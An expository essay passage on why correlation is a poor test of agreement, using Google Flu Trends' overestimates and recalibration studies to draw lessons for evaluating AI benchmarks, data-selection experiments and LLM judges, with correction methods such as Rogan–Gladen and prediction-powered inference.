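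The correlation can be completely different over a shorter window. For the five weeks from 23 December 2012, the figures in the table in Copeland and colleagues give an r of −0.76. Range restriction alone cannot explain a negative value, because the formula moves a correlation towards zero and never past it. The value is negative because GFT peaked three weeks late. That delay has little effect on the correlation over a whole season, since both series are low in autumn and spring and high in midwinter.

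Even this strongly negative correlation reflects little of GFT's error. The MSE for the five weeks was 23.2 squared percentage points, of which 20.8 was squared bias, because GFT's estimates were 4.56 percentage points too high on average.

The same table lists what four other models would have estimated. One was the existing model retrained on data from 2003 to 2012, and the others used different statistical methods. The correlations and errors below are calculated from the table.

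| Model | r with CDC's figures | MAE (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GFT as published | −0.76 | 4.56 |
| Existing model, retrained | −0.70 | 2.41 |
| Lasso | 0.06 | 1.87 |
| BSTS | −0.96 | 1.67 |
| Elastic Net | −0.45 | 1.13 |

BSTS had the worst correlation of the five models but the second-smallest error. Anyone choosing between it and the published model by correlation would have kept the published model, which had nearly three times the error. Google adopted Elastic Net, which had the smallest error. Five weeks are far too few to rank the models with confidence, but they do show that correlation and error can put two models in opposite orders.

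Machine translation researchers have the same problem. They test automatic metrics by correlating their scores with human ratings across a set of translation systems, and one very bad system can widen the spread of scores enough to produce a high correlation by itself. In *Tangled up in BLEU*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) found that a metric called YiSi-2 had a correlation of 0.92 with human ratings across 22 English-to-German systems. Removing two outlying systems lowered this to −0.01, and lowered the correlation for BLEU, a word-sequence score from 2002, from 0.97 to 0.81. For German to English, BLEU's correlation with human ratings was 1 on the systems ranked second to fifth and −1 on the top four. Mathur and colleagues warn that correlations are unstable in samples this small, and they found no consistent tendency for metrics to do worse on better systems.

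A low correlation can therefore be as misleading as a high one. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) tested three LLM judges on whether pairs of entries refer to the same thing. The judges' rank correlations with people's scores were between 0.86 and 0.92 overall, but between 0.23 and 0.41 on the pairs that did match. People had scored all of those pairs high, and the study notes that this lack of spread would by itself lower the correlation. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, also cautions that correlations within a narrow band of scores are low even when judges and people agree closely.

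### Errors that correlation does catch

Some errors of scale can lower the correlation. Suppose the true values are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in each of two seasons, and the estimates are double the true values in the first season and half of them in the second. The correlation, r, is 1 within each season but 0.58 when the seasons are combined, because the points lie on two different lines and no single line passes close to all of them.

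This is why the updated model's national R² was lower for its four seasons of live use together than for any one of them. Correlation falls when the scale of a model's estimates changes partway through the data, but not when the scale is wrong by the same factor throughout. An evaluator can therefore use it to check scale only with data from periods in which the scale differed. Even with such data, GFT's pooled r of 0.85 (an R² of 0.73) exceeds the 0.75 that Panda and colleagues treated as confirming that an LLM judge is reliable.

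### What to report instead

The basic recommendation is to report errors in the units of the quantity being estimated, using measures such as bias and mean absolute error (MAE). Fitting a line to the estimates and the true values also gives a slope and an intercept. Both matter because the estimates agree with the truth only if the slope is 1 and the intercept is 0.

The slope also depends on which variable is fitted to which. For one Austrian river, Gupta and colleagues found a slope of 0.77 when they fitted simulated flow to observed flow, and 0.96 when they fitted observed to simulated. The first helps answer whether a model would reproduce a flood if one occurred, and the second what flow to expect given a forecast. The two slopes always multiply to r². For GFT in 2012–13, a slope of 1.91 when GFT is fitted to the clinics' figure implies a slope of about 0.47 when the clinics' figure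 is fitted to GFT. An official who saw GFT rise by one point should therefore have expected the clinics' figure to rise by about half a point.

Bland and Altman recommend plotting the difference between the two measurements against their average, in what is now widely called a Bland–Altman plot. The analyst draws one line at the mean difference and two more, called the limits of agreement, at two standard deviations above and below it. About 95% of differences should fall between these limits. Estimates that are double the truth are easy to spot because the differences grow steadily from left to right. Bland and Altman suggest taking logarithms in that situation. Every difference then becomes the logarithm of 2, which shows that the estimates should be halved.

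Researchers have to judge for themselves how much disagreement on the plot is too much, and Bland and Altman think they should ideally decide this before they see the data. For a new way of measuring the oxygen in a patient's blood, the limits were −2.0 and 2.8 percentage points, which Bland and Altman considered close enough for the new method to replace the old one.

Those who prefer a single number can use the concordance correlation coefficient, which Lin introduced in *A concordance correlation coefficient to evaluate reproducibility* (1989). It measures how closely the points follow the line of equality:

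ρ_c = 2·r·s_x·s_y / (s_x² + s_y² + (x̄ − ȳ)²)

The concordance correlation coefficient equals r when the means and spreads match, and is closer to zero otherwise. For the doubled estimates it is 8/(8 + 2 + 9) = 8/19, or about 0.42, while r is 1. *Many-to-Many Mapping Between the Concordance Correlation Coefficient and the Mean Square Error* (Pandit and Schuller, 2019) reports that a series of competitions in recognising emotion from sound and video used to choose winners by RMSE and now uses concordance.

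They also prove that a smaller MSE does not guarantee a higher concordance. In the example, always answering 3 would give an MSE of 2, far better than the doubled estimates' 11, but a concordance of 0, because the answer never changes with the true value. Which is preferable depends on the purpose. A constant answer of 3 would be useless for spotting an epidemic, so there is a case for reporting correlation and error together. Concordance also has no units, so a hospital couldn't work out from a value of 0.42 how many patients to expect.

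Olson and colleagues recommend measuring what health officials need to know about an epidemic: when it starts, when it peaks and how large it is in total. They set a threshold for each series and counted an outbreak as starting in the first of several consecutive weeks above it. In 2012–13, GFT's national estimates crossed their threshold eight weeks before the clinics' figures crossed theirs, and its New York City estimates were eleven weeks early. GFT got the city's peak week right, but it estimated a peak of 12.7% when the hospitals recorded 5.9%. Olson and colleagues also reasoned that a steady ratio of GFT's total excess to the clinics', from one outbreak to the next, would indicate consistent monitoring, but the ratio varied widely.

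Better measures might not have changed much in 2008. Google had only just fitted the model, and the test weeks included no pandemic, so the average error would probably have been small too. According to Copeland and colleagues, the MAE from GFT's launch until the 2012–13 season was just 0.30 percentage points. Better measures also help only if someone acts on them. Cook and colleagues calculated the RMSE and the bias for 2009 and still concluded that GFT had performed well. The view is therefore a better explanation of why evaluators misjudged GFT than of why its estimates went wrong. Signed errors would have been most useful in 2012, when GFT's estimates had exceeded CDC's figures almost every week since August 2011.

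Some AI researchers already follow this advice. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) measures LLM judges by mean absolute error and signed bias as well as by two kinds of correlation, and *Evaluating RAG-Fusion with RAGElo* (2024) includes a Bland–Altman plot of an LLM judge against experts. In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026), Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao studied ways to predict a model's full benchmark score from a small sample of the questions. They reported both errors and rank correlations, and found that when they had data from few models, one method had the lowest errors but ranked models comparatively poorly.

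Some work still treats correlation as evidence of agreement. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) compared several LLM judges with one another and described their correlations, which ranged from 0.78 to 0.90, as a "high level of agreement". One pair had a correlation of 0.895, although the first judge's scores were on average 0.122 lower than the second's.

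## The view that order and timing are what matter

In their 2013 paper on GFT's overestimate the previous winter, Copeland and colleagues at Google write that the primary measures of accuracy were the start and the peak of the season, and that the number of cases was generally a secondary concern. By that standard, correlation was not such a bad test, since doubling every estimate leaves the peak in the same week.

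This view has some merit. Even the CDC's clinic data cannot show how many people are ill, and some of what health officials do, such as warning the public that the season has begun, depends mostly on timing. The AI version is that a benchmark can rank models correctly even if its scores mean little by themselves. The evidence for that is much better than the evidence for GFT's timing.

### GFT's record on timing

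Olson and colleagues compared the start and peak of each outbreak in GFT's estimates with those in the clinics' data. Their threshold for the start was the top of the range that Serfling regression predicts for weeks without an epidemic. The table gives the national results for GFT's live estimates.

| Outbreak | GFT's start | GFT's peak |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2008–09 | 1 week early | 2 weeks late |
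| Spring 2009 | never registered | never registered |
| Autumn 2009 | not measurable | right week |
| 2010–11 | 1 week late | 2 weeks late |
| 2011–12 | 8 weeks early | 1 week early |
| 2012–13 | 8 weeks early | 3 weeks late |

Autumn 2009 best supports Google's view. GFT underestimated the excess illness by about a quarter, but its national estimate peaked in the right week. Start dates can't be compared because the clinics' figures were already above the threshold when the season began.

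In 2012–13 GFT failed by Google's own criterion. The flu season began in late September by GFT's estimates and in late November by the clinics' figures. GFT's peak also came late, which mattered because GFT was meant to provide estimates one or two weeks before CDC's reports. On CDC's usual schedule, the figure for the first week after the true peak was due on 11 January, but GFT's estimate did not fall until the week beginning 20 January. Unless CDC's first-published figures did not show the drop, someone who relied on CDC's reports instead of GFT would have learned sooner that flu was declining.

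The start date of a season also depends partly on the level of the estimates, which weakens Google's argument. Olson and colleagues calculated each series' threshold from that series. If GFT had always been double the truth, its threshold would also have been about double, and the start date would not have changed. GFT crossed its threshold early because its estimates had become too high relative to its own past. For an official who compared GFT with CDC's baseline, even a constant error could have given the wrong start date.

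GFT's estimates did not keep outbreaks in order of size either. The autumn 2009 wave was more than twice as large as the 2012–13 season in the clinics' figures, with a total weekly excess of 59.2 percentage points against 27.3. GFT's totals were 43.8 for the 2009 wave and 73.2 for 2012–13, which reversed the order. GFT's correlation with the clinics' figures was at least 0.95 within each season, but the scale of its estimates had changed between them.

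Google's choice of a replacement is hard to reconcile with the priorities in its paper. All four alternative models would have peaked late too, according to the weekly figures that Copeland and colleagues list. Elastic Net, the one Google adopted, would have cut the peak estimate from 10.56% to 6.20%, close to CDC's 6.07%, but its peak was still two weeks late. The new model thus improved the estimate of the peak's size, a secondary measure, far more than its timing, a primary one. The same paper notes that officials used predicted flu incidence to decide how to stock and distribute vaccine, which requires some idea of how much flu there is. GFT's website also graded each week's activity from "minimal" to "intense", which gave users a level even if Google didn't think of it as one.

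### Rankings of image classifiers

In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt (2025) lists the usual complaints about benchmarks, including that they invite gaming and that their results transfer poorly to the real world. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt accepts all of these complaints but still defends benchmarks. Accuracy figures do not carry over to another dataset, even a similar one, but model rankings carry over surprisingly well. Hardt therefore calls rankings "the primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks".

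The best-known evidence comes from an earlier generation of AI. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) examined two benchmarks that test whether a model can name what is in a picture. CIFAR-10 has tiny images in ten categories, and ImageNet has larger ones in 1,000. Researchers had competed on the same test images for almost a decade, so their models might have become good at those images and little else. Recht and colleagues built a new test set for each benchmark from the original image source, followed the original collection and labelling procedures as closely as they could, and tested existing models on the new images.

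Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the order of the models hardly changed. On ImageNet, the models that had ranked 21st and 64th kept those ranks. The first-placed model fell to third and the fourth rose to first, but only 0.4 points had originally separated those two. The new scores were also predictable from the old ones. New ImageNet accuracy was roughly 1.11 times the old accuracy minus 20.2 points, so 80% became about 69% and 60% became about 46%.

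The level of accuracy depended on small details of how the team picked images. They asked crowd workers which candidate pictures showed a given object, then built three versions of the ImageNet test set, all with correct labels. In one version, workers had chosen the images about as often as the original ones, and average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test. It was 3.2 points lower with a stricter cut-off for how often workers had chosen an image, and 2.1 points higher on the images they had chosen most often. That 14-point range is about as wide as the gap between the best and worst of nearly all the convolutional networks the team tested, which were the standard image models of the time.

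The size of the drop was partly an artefact. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) re-measured how often workers chose each image and corrected for a bias in how the replication had used such measurements. Only about 3.6 of the 11.7 points they started from remained unexplained. Hardt's argument still holds, because it depends on the order of the models, not the size of the drop.

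Why would the order hold when the level doesn't? Recht and colleagues offer a simple model, which they say is an illustration and not the true explanation. Each classifier has a skill s. The difficulty of the images follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the classifier's accuracy is

Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

where Φ converts a number into a probability between 0 and 1, using the standard bell curve. Take two classifiers with skills of 2 and 1, and let σ be 1. If the average difficulty is 0, they score 92% and 76%. If it rises to 1, they score 76% and 50%. Harder images lower both scores, but the more skilled classifier always stays ahead.

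This works because the model assumes that each classifier has a single level of skill and that the same images are hard for all of them. The ranking can change when those assumptions fail. In a small experiment on CIFAR-10, Recht and colleagues found that the new images that were hardest for the classifiers were not significantly harder for people. The ranking of classifiers could therefore stay the same on a new test set even if a claim that they had overtaken humans no longer held.

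GFT's errors violated the same kind of assumption. A new test set uses the same images for every model, but the searches that inflated GFT's estimates inflated some weeks and seasons more than others. An AI metric that tracks a single product from month to month is in much the same position as GFT was, while one that compares several models on one day is safer.

Later work extended the finding about rankings, with exceptions. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, built a dataset as large as ImageNet's but deliberately unlike it, with different categories and noisy web images that no person had labelled. They trained nine influential model designs on it from scratch. Accuracy ranged from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the nine designs ranked in exactly the same order on both. Salaudeen and Hardt warn against extending this result to benchmark scores as measures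 of what a model can do.

The exceptions mostly concern the better models. *ImageNot*'s result covers designs that span many years of progress, and smaller gains may not transfer. *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (2023) tested six datasets from practical applications. On four, designs newer than VGG, a leading network from 2014, brought little or no improvement. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) re-scored models against corrected labels and found that the link between old and new scores weakened as models improved.

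Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, review much of this evidence as philosophers of science. They conclude that ImageNet supports inferences about which models are better at classifying images in general, but that researchers should be cautious about using it to infer an actual error rate. This seems right for ImageNet, but it is less clear that it holds for language models, which have since become the main subject of benchmarking.

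### Rankings of language models

*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) ranked 61 language models on each of 24 benchmarks and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of models that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average was 0.52, so two benchmarks agreed about which of two models was better roughly 76% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Benchmarks on the same subject did not agree much more often, and pairs of mathematics benchmarks averaged 0.55.

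Hardt's explanation is that language models are unequally prepared for tests. Developers train them on different and often undisclosed collections of text, so a weaker model's training data may include more material that resembles a particular test. To even out preparation, Zhang and colleagues gave every model the same extra training for each benchmark before testing it. Average τ rose to 0.76, or agreement on the order of about 88% of model pairs, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

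This is good evidence for the explanation, but the remedy ranks models by how good they would be after further training, whereas most people use a model as it comes. Zhang and colleagues accept that direct testing is still useful for comparing models used that way. The models in their study were also small, with at most 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), so the rankings might not extend to stronger models.

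Question wording affects language models too, and again it seems to change their scores more than their order. *The Wording Effect* (2026) tested eight models on three benchmarks and found that accuracy varied by an average of 74.7 percentage points across equally valid phrasings of each problem. *Brittlebench* (2026) altered benchmark prompts with typos, paraphrases and other changes. Most rank correlations stayed above 0.8, but they fell as low as 0.63 for a change as trivial as line breaks. The studies used different models and alterations, so the comparison is only rough.

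Hardt adds that the stability of the ImageNet years does not extend to benchmarks that combine many tasks into one ranking. On some popular benchmarks of this kind, adding a few weak models can change the order of the leaders, even though the leaders themselves are unchanged. Hardt's defence of rankings therefore applies only to a single task for which the competitors had similar preparation, and it leaves aside what happens once developers start gaming a leaderboard.

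### Choosing data with small experiments

Developers of language models rely on the order of results when they choose training data. Training a large model on every candidate dataset would cost too much, so they train a small model on each one instead. They don't expect the small and large models to get the same scores, but they assume that the dataset that produces the best small model will also produce the best large one.

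Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, tested how often this works. They trained 1,050 models on 25 datasets, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, repeating each combination with three random starting points. For every pair of datasets, they checked whether a small model's results identified the one that gave better average results on ten multiple-choice benchmarks at 1 billion parameters. They call the share of pairs ranked correctly "decision accuracy", to distinguish it from prediction error, the gap between a predicted score and the actual one.

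Rankings from models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted which of two datasets would produce the better large model about 80% of the time, or for about 240 of the 300 possible pairs of 25 datasets. Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight methods that fit a curve to the scores of several small models and extrapolate it to predict the large model's score as well as the winner. For the same amount of computing, none of the eight chose better than ranking the datasets at one small size. This is probably the clearest support for the view that order is enough.

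The method's reliability varies a lot between tests. For ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, even tiny models were informative. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, picks were much better than chance only when they were based on partly trained models of the full 1-billion-parameter size. Magnusson and colleagues found that picks are more reliable when scores differ widely between datasets and vary little between repeated training runs. Ranking at one size also cannot detect a dataset that starts behind and overtakes the others as models grow, which they saw happen frequently.

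How the small models are trained also matters. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) drew on more than 20,000 training runs and found rank correlations below 0.75 between small and large models at standard learning rates (the size of the adjustments made to a model during training). With much smaller learning rates, the correlations were above 0.92. This is encouraging for the defence because it means people can improve a ranking without first getting the level right.

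*Signal and Noise* (2025) also treats decision accuracy and the error in predicted scores as separate measures. This seems better than asking whether a small experiment is "predictive" in general, because a method can do well on one measure and poorly on the other.

### Choices and thresholds

Whether an error in level matters depends on the decision. Suppose estimates of flu are always double the truth. A health department that can send a mobile clinic to only one of two towns will still send it to the town with more flu. But if the department has set an alarm to go off at 5%, it will go off when the true figure is 2.5%. A hospital that uses the estimates to plan staffing will prepare for twice as many flu patients as it gets.

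In the five weeks from 23 December 2012, an alarm set at 5% would have gone off every week if it were based on GFT's estimates, but only in the first week if it were based on CDC's figures.

The same distinction applies to AI metrics. A developer might decide to release a chatbot only if it gives dangerous advice in fewer than 1% of test conversations, and measure this with an LLM judge that catches half of the cases. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice in 1.8% of conversations would appear to do so in 0.9%, and the developer would release it. The developer could still use the judge to find out which of two chatbots is safer, provided it misses about the same share of cases for both. A high rank correlation with human ratings would be relevant evidence for choosing between the two chatbots, but almost no evidence that either is below the limit.

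The proviso matters in practice. According to *RankShift* (2026), which surveys research on unstable rankings, a study called SafetyRepro found that changing only the test configuration could reverse which model looked safer on each AI safety benchmark it tested.

Many decisions that look like simple choices also depend on the size of the difference between the options. If one model costs twice as much as another, a buyer needs to know how much better it is. Rankings are least reliable when the gap is small, but a wrong choice also does the least harm then, so a count of correct picks can make a method look worse than it is in practice. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* addresses this by also reporting how much performance a team loses by following the small models' choice instead of the best one.

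A ranking also has a winner even when every candidate is bad. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, in which researchers submitted 160 models to predict how the lives of American teenagers would turn out, using surveys of more than 4,200 families. A score of 1 meant perfect prediction, and 0 meant doing no better than guessing the average. The best scores were 0.23 for household material hardship, 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for layoffs. The ranking would be enough for someone who had to pick one of the 160 models, but someone deciding whether to use any of them to plan social services would need the scores.

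## The view that the fault was a lack of recalibration

CDC published a new figure every week for the quantity GFT estimated, but until 2014 GFT's model didn't incorporate these figures during the season. Several research teams see this as the main fault. They think searches carried real information about flu, and the estimates went wrong because nobody recalibrated them by using new CDC data to correct their level and scale. If they are right, GFT's high correlation was a fair sign that it could be useful, provided someone kept correcting it.

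### Predictable errors

From August 2011, GFT's estimates were too high almost every week, so subtracting the recent average error would have helped. Lazer and colleagues also found that an error in one week tended to carry over into the next, and that the errors varied with the time of year. They partly blamed Google's decision to leave past CDC reports and the season out of the model.

To measure the effect of this decision, they compared GFT with two simple models. One ignored searches and used only the week of the year and CDC's figures from two to four weeks earlier. The other combined the week of the year and CDC's figure from two weeks earlier with GFT's current estimate and its errors two and three weeks earlier. If GFT had been two points too high two weeks earlier, this model could lower the current estimate. On data the models had not been fitted to, the MAE was 0.486 percentage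 points for GFT, 0.311 for the model without searches and 0.232 for the combined model. Adding search data therefore cut the CDC-only model's error by a quarter, although GFT alone was less accurate than the model without searches.

In the same comparison for 2013–14, after Google had revised GFT, the MAE was 0.211 for GFT, 0.233 for the model without search data and 0.085 for the model that combined the two. The combined model's national advantage could have been due to chance, since there were only thirty weeks of data, but its advantage across the ten regions was statistically significant.

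### Re-weighting the searches every week

ARGO, the model that Yang and colleagues proposed in 2015, goes further. GFT added its queries together and applied one fixed line to the total. ARGO gives each query its own weight and refits all the weights every week:

y_t = μ + α₁·y_(t−1) + … + α₅₂·y_(t−52) + β₁·X_(1,t) + … + β₁₀₀·X_(100,t) + ε_t

Here y_t is the logit of CDC's figure for week t, and the X terms are the logarithms of that week's search volumes for 100 queries. The α weights set how much each of the past 52 CDC figures counts, and the β weights do the same for the queries. μ is a constant and ε_t is the error.

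Each week's fit uses only the previous 104 weeks, so old search habits drop out of the model after two years. With so few weeks, the model has more weights than data points, and ordinary least squares has no unique solution. Yang and colleagues therefore add a penalty on the total size of the weights, which pushes many of them to exactly zero. On average, only 14 of the 100 queries kept a nonzero weight. The penalty often removed "basketball standings" and "march vacation", which were both on the early list of queries.

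The table gives each method's RMSE as a multiple of the error from repeating the previous week's CDC figure. A method with a value above 1 is less accurate than repeating that figure.

| Method | March 2009–July 2015 | 2012–13 season |
|---|---|---|
| ARGO | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Last three CDC figures plus GFT | 0.91 | 1.28 |
| Last three CDC figures | 0.96 | 1.19 |
| GFT | 2.22 | 4.45 |

ARGO's MAE over the whole period was 0.65 times that of using the previous week's figure as the estimate, against 1.83 for GFT. These results support the view that searches were useful, but give less support to the idea that GFT only needed correcting. Combining GFT with recent CDC figures removed most of GFT's error, but the result was barely better than using the CDC figures alone, and in 2012–13 it was worse. ARGO's advantage probably comes largely from changing the weights of individual queries, which nobody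 can do with GFT's published total.

Preis and Moat (2014), in *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches*, found the published estimates more useful. They retrained a forecasting model every week from January 2010 to September 2013, with and without GFT as an input. Adding GFT cut the MAE by 16.0% when the model learned from the previous 32 weeks, by 21.3% with 16 weeks and by 52.7% with four. The last figure makes GFT look more useful than it was, because a model with only four weeks of CDC data to learn from predicts poorly on its own. The shorter windows may also explain why GFT did better here than in Yang and colleagues' test, since a model trained on only a few months of data can adjust faster when GFT starts to overestimate flu.

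All these researchers built their corrections after GFT had failed, and how it had failed was widely known by 2014. They also had CDC's revised figures, but ARGO's results hardly changed when Yang and colleagues reran it with the unrevised ones.

### Kandula and Shaman's correction

Kandula and Shaman, who call GFT's bad reputation "probably misplaced", argue that critics held the service to goals it was never designed to meet.

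Their own correction uses a random forest, a method that averages the predictions of many decision trees. Its inputs are CDC's three latest weekly figures, GFT's estimates for those weeks and GFT's estimate for the week CDC has not yet reported. For the season in progress, they used CDC's figures as first published. Across the country and its ten regions, the correction cut GFT's mean squared error by 44%, from 0.382 to 0.215. A forecast from CDC's reports alone had an error of 0.301, so adding the search data again reduced the error.

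The 44% excludes 2012–13, which Kandula and Shaman report separately because its errors would outweigh those of the other seasons. Their abstract gives a reduction of 80% for that season, but their table shows the error falling from 5.753 to 0.617, which is 89%. By either figure, the correction would have prevented the season's extreme errors. But the forecast from CDC's reports alone had an error of 0.431 that season, so health officials would still have done better without the search data.

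Kandula and Shaman also say that corrected GFT was more accurate than CDC's own first reports, but their tables don't seem to support this. The error of 0.301 appears to be for a forecast made a week ahead, whereas the first reports had an error of 0.143 in the seasons studied, again leaving out 2012–13. The corrected estimates were less accurate than those reports but available about a week sooner.

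Adding that extra week of corrected GFT to forecasts one to four weeks ahead lowered their mean squared error by about a fifth overall, though not in every region. Kandula and Shaman also report that their own search-based estimates, in live use, made no large errors in 2017–18 and 2018–19, two seasons with unusually large and long outbreaks.

### What correction could not fix

Retraining the model on more years of data would not have been enough. When Copeland and colleagues at Google retrained the existing model on data from 2003 to 2012, it still estimated 8.21% for GFT's worst week, when the CDC figure was 4.52%. Retraining therefore removed only about two-fifths of the error. The team concedes that more data alone does not settle how to handle "truly anomalous years".

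The correction had to use data from the same season. A simple method is to multiply each GFT estimate by the ratio of CDC's figure to GFT's from the previous week. The table applies this method to the figures that Copeland and colleagues list, which are percentages of doctor visits.

| Week beginning | CDC | GFT | GFT, corrected | Previous week's CDC figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 December 2012 | 4.65 | 8.62 | 6.62 | 6.07 |
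| 6 January 2013 | 4.33 | 10.11 | 5.45 | 4.65 |
| 13 January 2013 | 4.52 | 10.56 | 4.52 | 4.33 |
| 20 January 2013 | 4.22 | 9.41 | 4.03 | 4.52 |

The correction reduces the MAE over these four weeks from 5.2 points to 0.8. In GFT's worst week the corrected estimate is exactly right, partly by luck. But in the week of 30 December, just after flu had peaked, the estimate is still two points too high, because the previous week's ratio did not yet reflect how far GFT was drifting. Repeating the previous week's CDC figure gives an MAE of 0.6 points, slightly better than the correction. The calculation uses CDC's final figures, which somewhat favors both methods.

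Any correction based on past errors works while the error is stable but lags when the error changes, which tends to happen when officials most need the estimate. ARGO missed the 2012–13 peak by a week, which Yang and colleagues attribute to an unprecedented surge in searches. It also underestimated flu in the first week of the 2009 pandemic, because it was then weighted toward the normal seasonal pattern. The estimates recovered after the next refit shifted weight to the searches.

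### When to refit

Recalibrating an old model is usually cheaper than fitting a new one. *Some models are useful, but when?* (Hoffman, Salerno and colleagues, 2025) uses GFT to illustrate a method for choosing between recalibrating, fitting a new model and doing nothing. The method borrows from portfolio theory, which describes how investors weigh returns against uncertainty. The return on recalibration is uncertain because nobody knows how far the old model has drifted until they have paid for new data. Fitting a new model removes the drift. The method favours the option with the lowest expected error after a penalty for uncertainty, and the size of the penalty depends on how cautious the user is.

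They applied this to the 2008, 2009 and 2011 flu seasons, using only data from before each decision. In 2008, keeping the old model and recalibrating it was the better choice at almost every level of caution. In 2009 the results were split about evenly between the options, and by 2011 refitting was better at nearly every level. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that Google should have refitted the model in 2008 or 2009, and definitely before 2011.

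The dates are suggestive at best. Google has never published its costs, so the analysis assumes that a CDC data point costs twice as much as a search data point and that a refit costs as much as five CDC data points. It also covers only estimates for the region that includes New York and New Jersey. Google replaced the model in September 2009, so the growing preference for refitting may not reflect a single model becoming steadily less accurate. The method also assumes that a new model will be about as accurate as the old one was when it was new. That assumption can fail, as with Google's retrained model, whose estimates were still far too high in January 2013.

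### Correcting an LLM judge

AI metrics can also be recalibrated. Suppose an LLM judge marks each answer as right or wrong. People grade a sample of the same answers to estimate how often the judge marks right answers wrong and wrong answers right. Evaluators then use these two error rates to correct the overall score it gives the remaining answers.

Epidemiology has had a formula for this since 1978, when Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for screening tests. A test's sensitivity is the share of sick people it flags, and its specificity is the share of healthy people it clears. For a judge, sensitivity is the share of right answers it passes, and specificity is the share of wrong answers it fails. The answers a judge passes are a mix of right answers and wrong ones that slipped through:

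observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen formula:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70 passes 60% of a model's answers, the true pass rate is (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.30/0.65, or about 46%.

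With the same judge, a model that is right 20% of the time scores 43%, and one that is right 50% of the time scores 62.5%. The judge ranks the two models correctly but shrinks the gap between them from 30 points to 19.5. For any model, the judge's score is 30 points plus 0.65 times the true rate. Across many models, the correlation between the judge's scores and the true rates would therefore be 1, apart from sampling noise, even though the judge more than doubles the weaker model's score.

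Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply the formula to LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* and add a confidence interval that accounts for error in both the human-graded sample and the judge's scores. They point out that a judge's raw score overstates the performance of weak models and understates that of strong ones. For the judge above, the raw score changes from too high to too low at a true rate of about 86%.

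The interval can be wide. For the 46% above, Lee and colleagues' formula gives an interval of roughly 38% to 54% with 200 human labels split evenly between right and wrong answers, even if the judge grades an unlimited number of answers. In one of their examples, about 200 labels give an interval narrower than ten points, but the judge in that example passes 30% of wrong answers and 30% of all answers, so the estimated true rate is zero and the interval can't extend below it. They suggest labeling a small pilot sample to find out whether right or wrong answers contribute more uncertainty, then using more of the labels on that kind.

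The formula can produce impossible rates when there are very few labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether items that language models recommended were in a given catalogue. For Amazon, the correction changed the rates but not the order of the catalogues. For MovieLens, a film dataset, people had labelled only three items as missing from the catalogue, so the estimate of specificity was based on those three alone. Three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

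### Prediction-powered inference

A newer method, prediction-powered inference, doesn't need the judge's two error rates. It measures directly how far the judge's average is from the human average on the graded sample, then applies that difference to everything else. The version called PPI++ can be written as

estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average on all answers − judge's average on the graded sample)

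Suppose people grade 200 randomly chosen answers from a model and pass 47%, while the judge passes 61% of the same 200 and 60% of all 10,000 answers. With λ = 1, the estimate is 47 + (60 − 61) = 46%. The judge's higher pass rate cancels out, leaving only a correction for the sample being slightly easier than the full set. The weight λ depends on how well the judge's grades track people's. If the judge is useless, λ is close to zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human grades.

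Lazer and colleagues did something close to this when they gave their model GFT's recent errors, and Hoffman and colleagues recalibrate with PPI++. The AI version has an advantage because people can grade answers from the model under test, whereas GFT's correction had to come from earlier weeks.

The two corrections rely on different assumptions. Prediction-powered inference needs a graded sample that is representative of all the answers. Rogan–Gladen still works when the sample has too many right or wrong answers, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in the sample as in the full set. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) shows the trade-off with a third method, which calibrates a judge's continuous scores instead of its right-or-wrong verdicts. That method needed fewer labels, but it was off by 14 points when 30% or 70% of the graded answers were right and that share did not match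 the test data. Rogan–Gladen's average bias stayed below 0.7 points. When the shares do match, PPI++, a form of prediction-powered inference, is more precise than Rogan–Gladen, according to Fiedler's summary of *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026).

### How many labels a judge can save

If people have to grade some answers anyway, adding unlimited judge scores with the best choice of λ multiplies the variance of the estimate by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between the judge's and people's verdicts on individual answers. With r = 0.9, evaluators need only about a fifth as many human labels for the same precision, and with r = 0.5 they need three-quarters as many. Correlation is the right measure for this purpose because the human labels already correct any error in the judge's average score.

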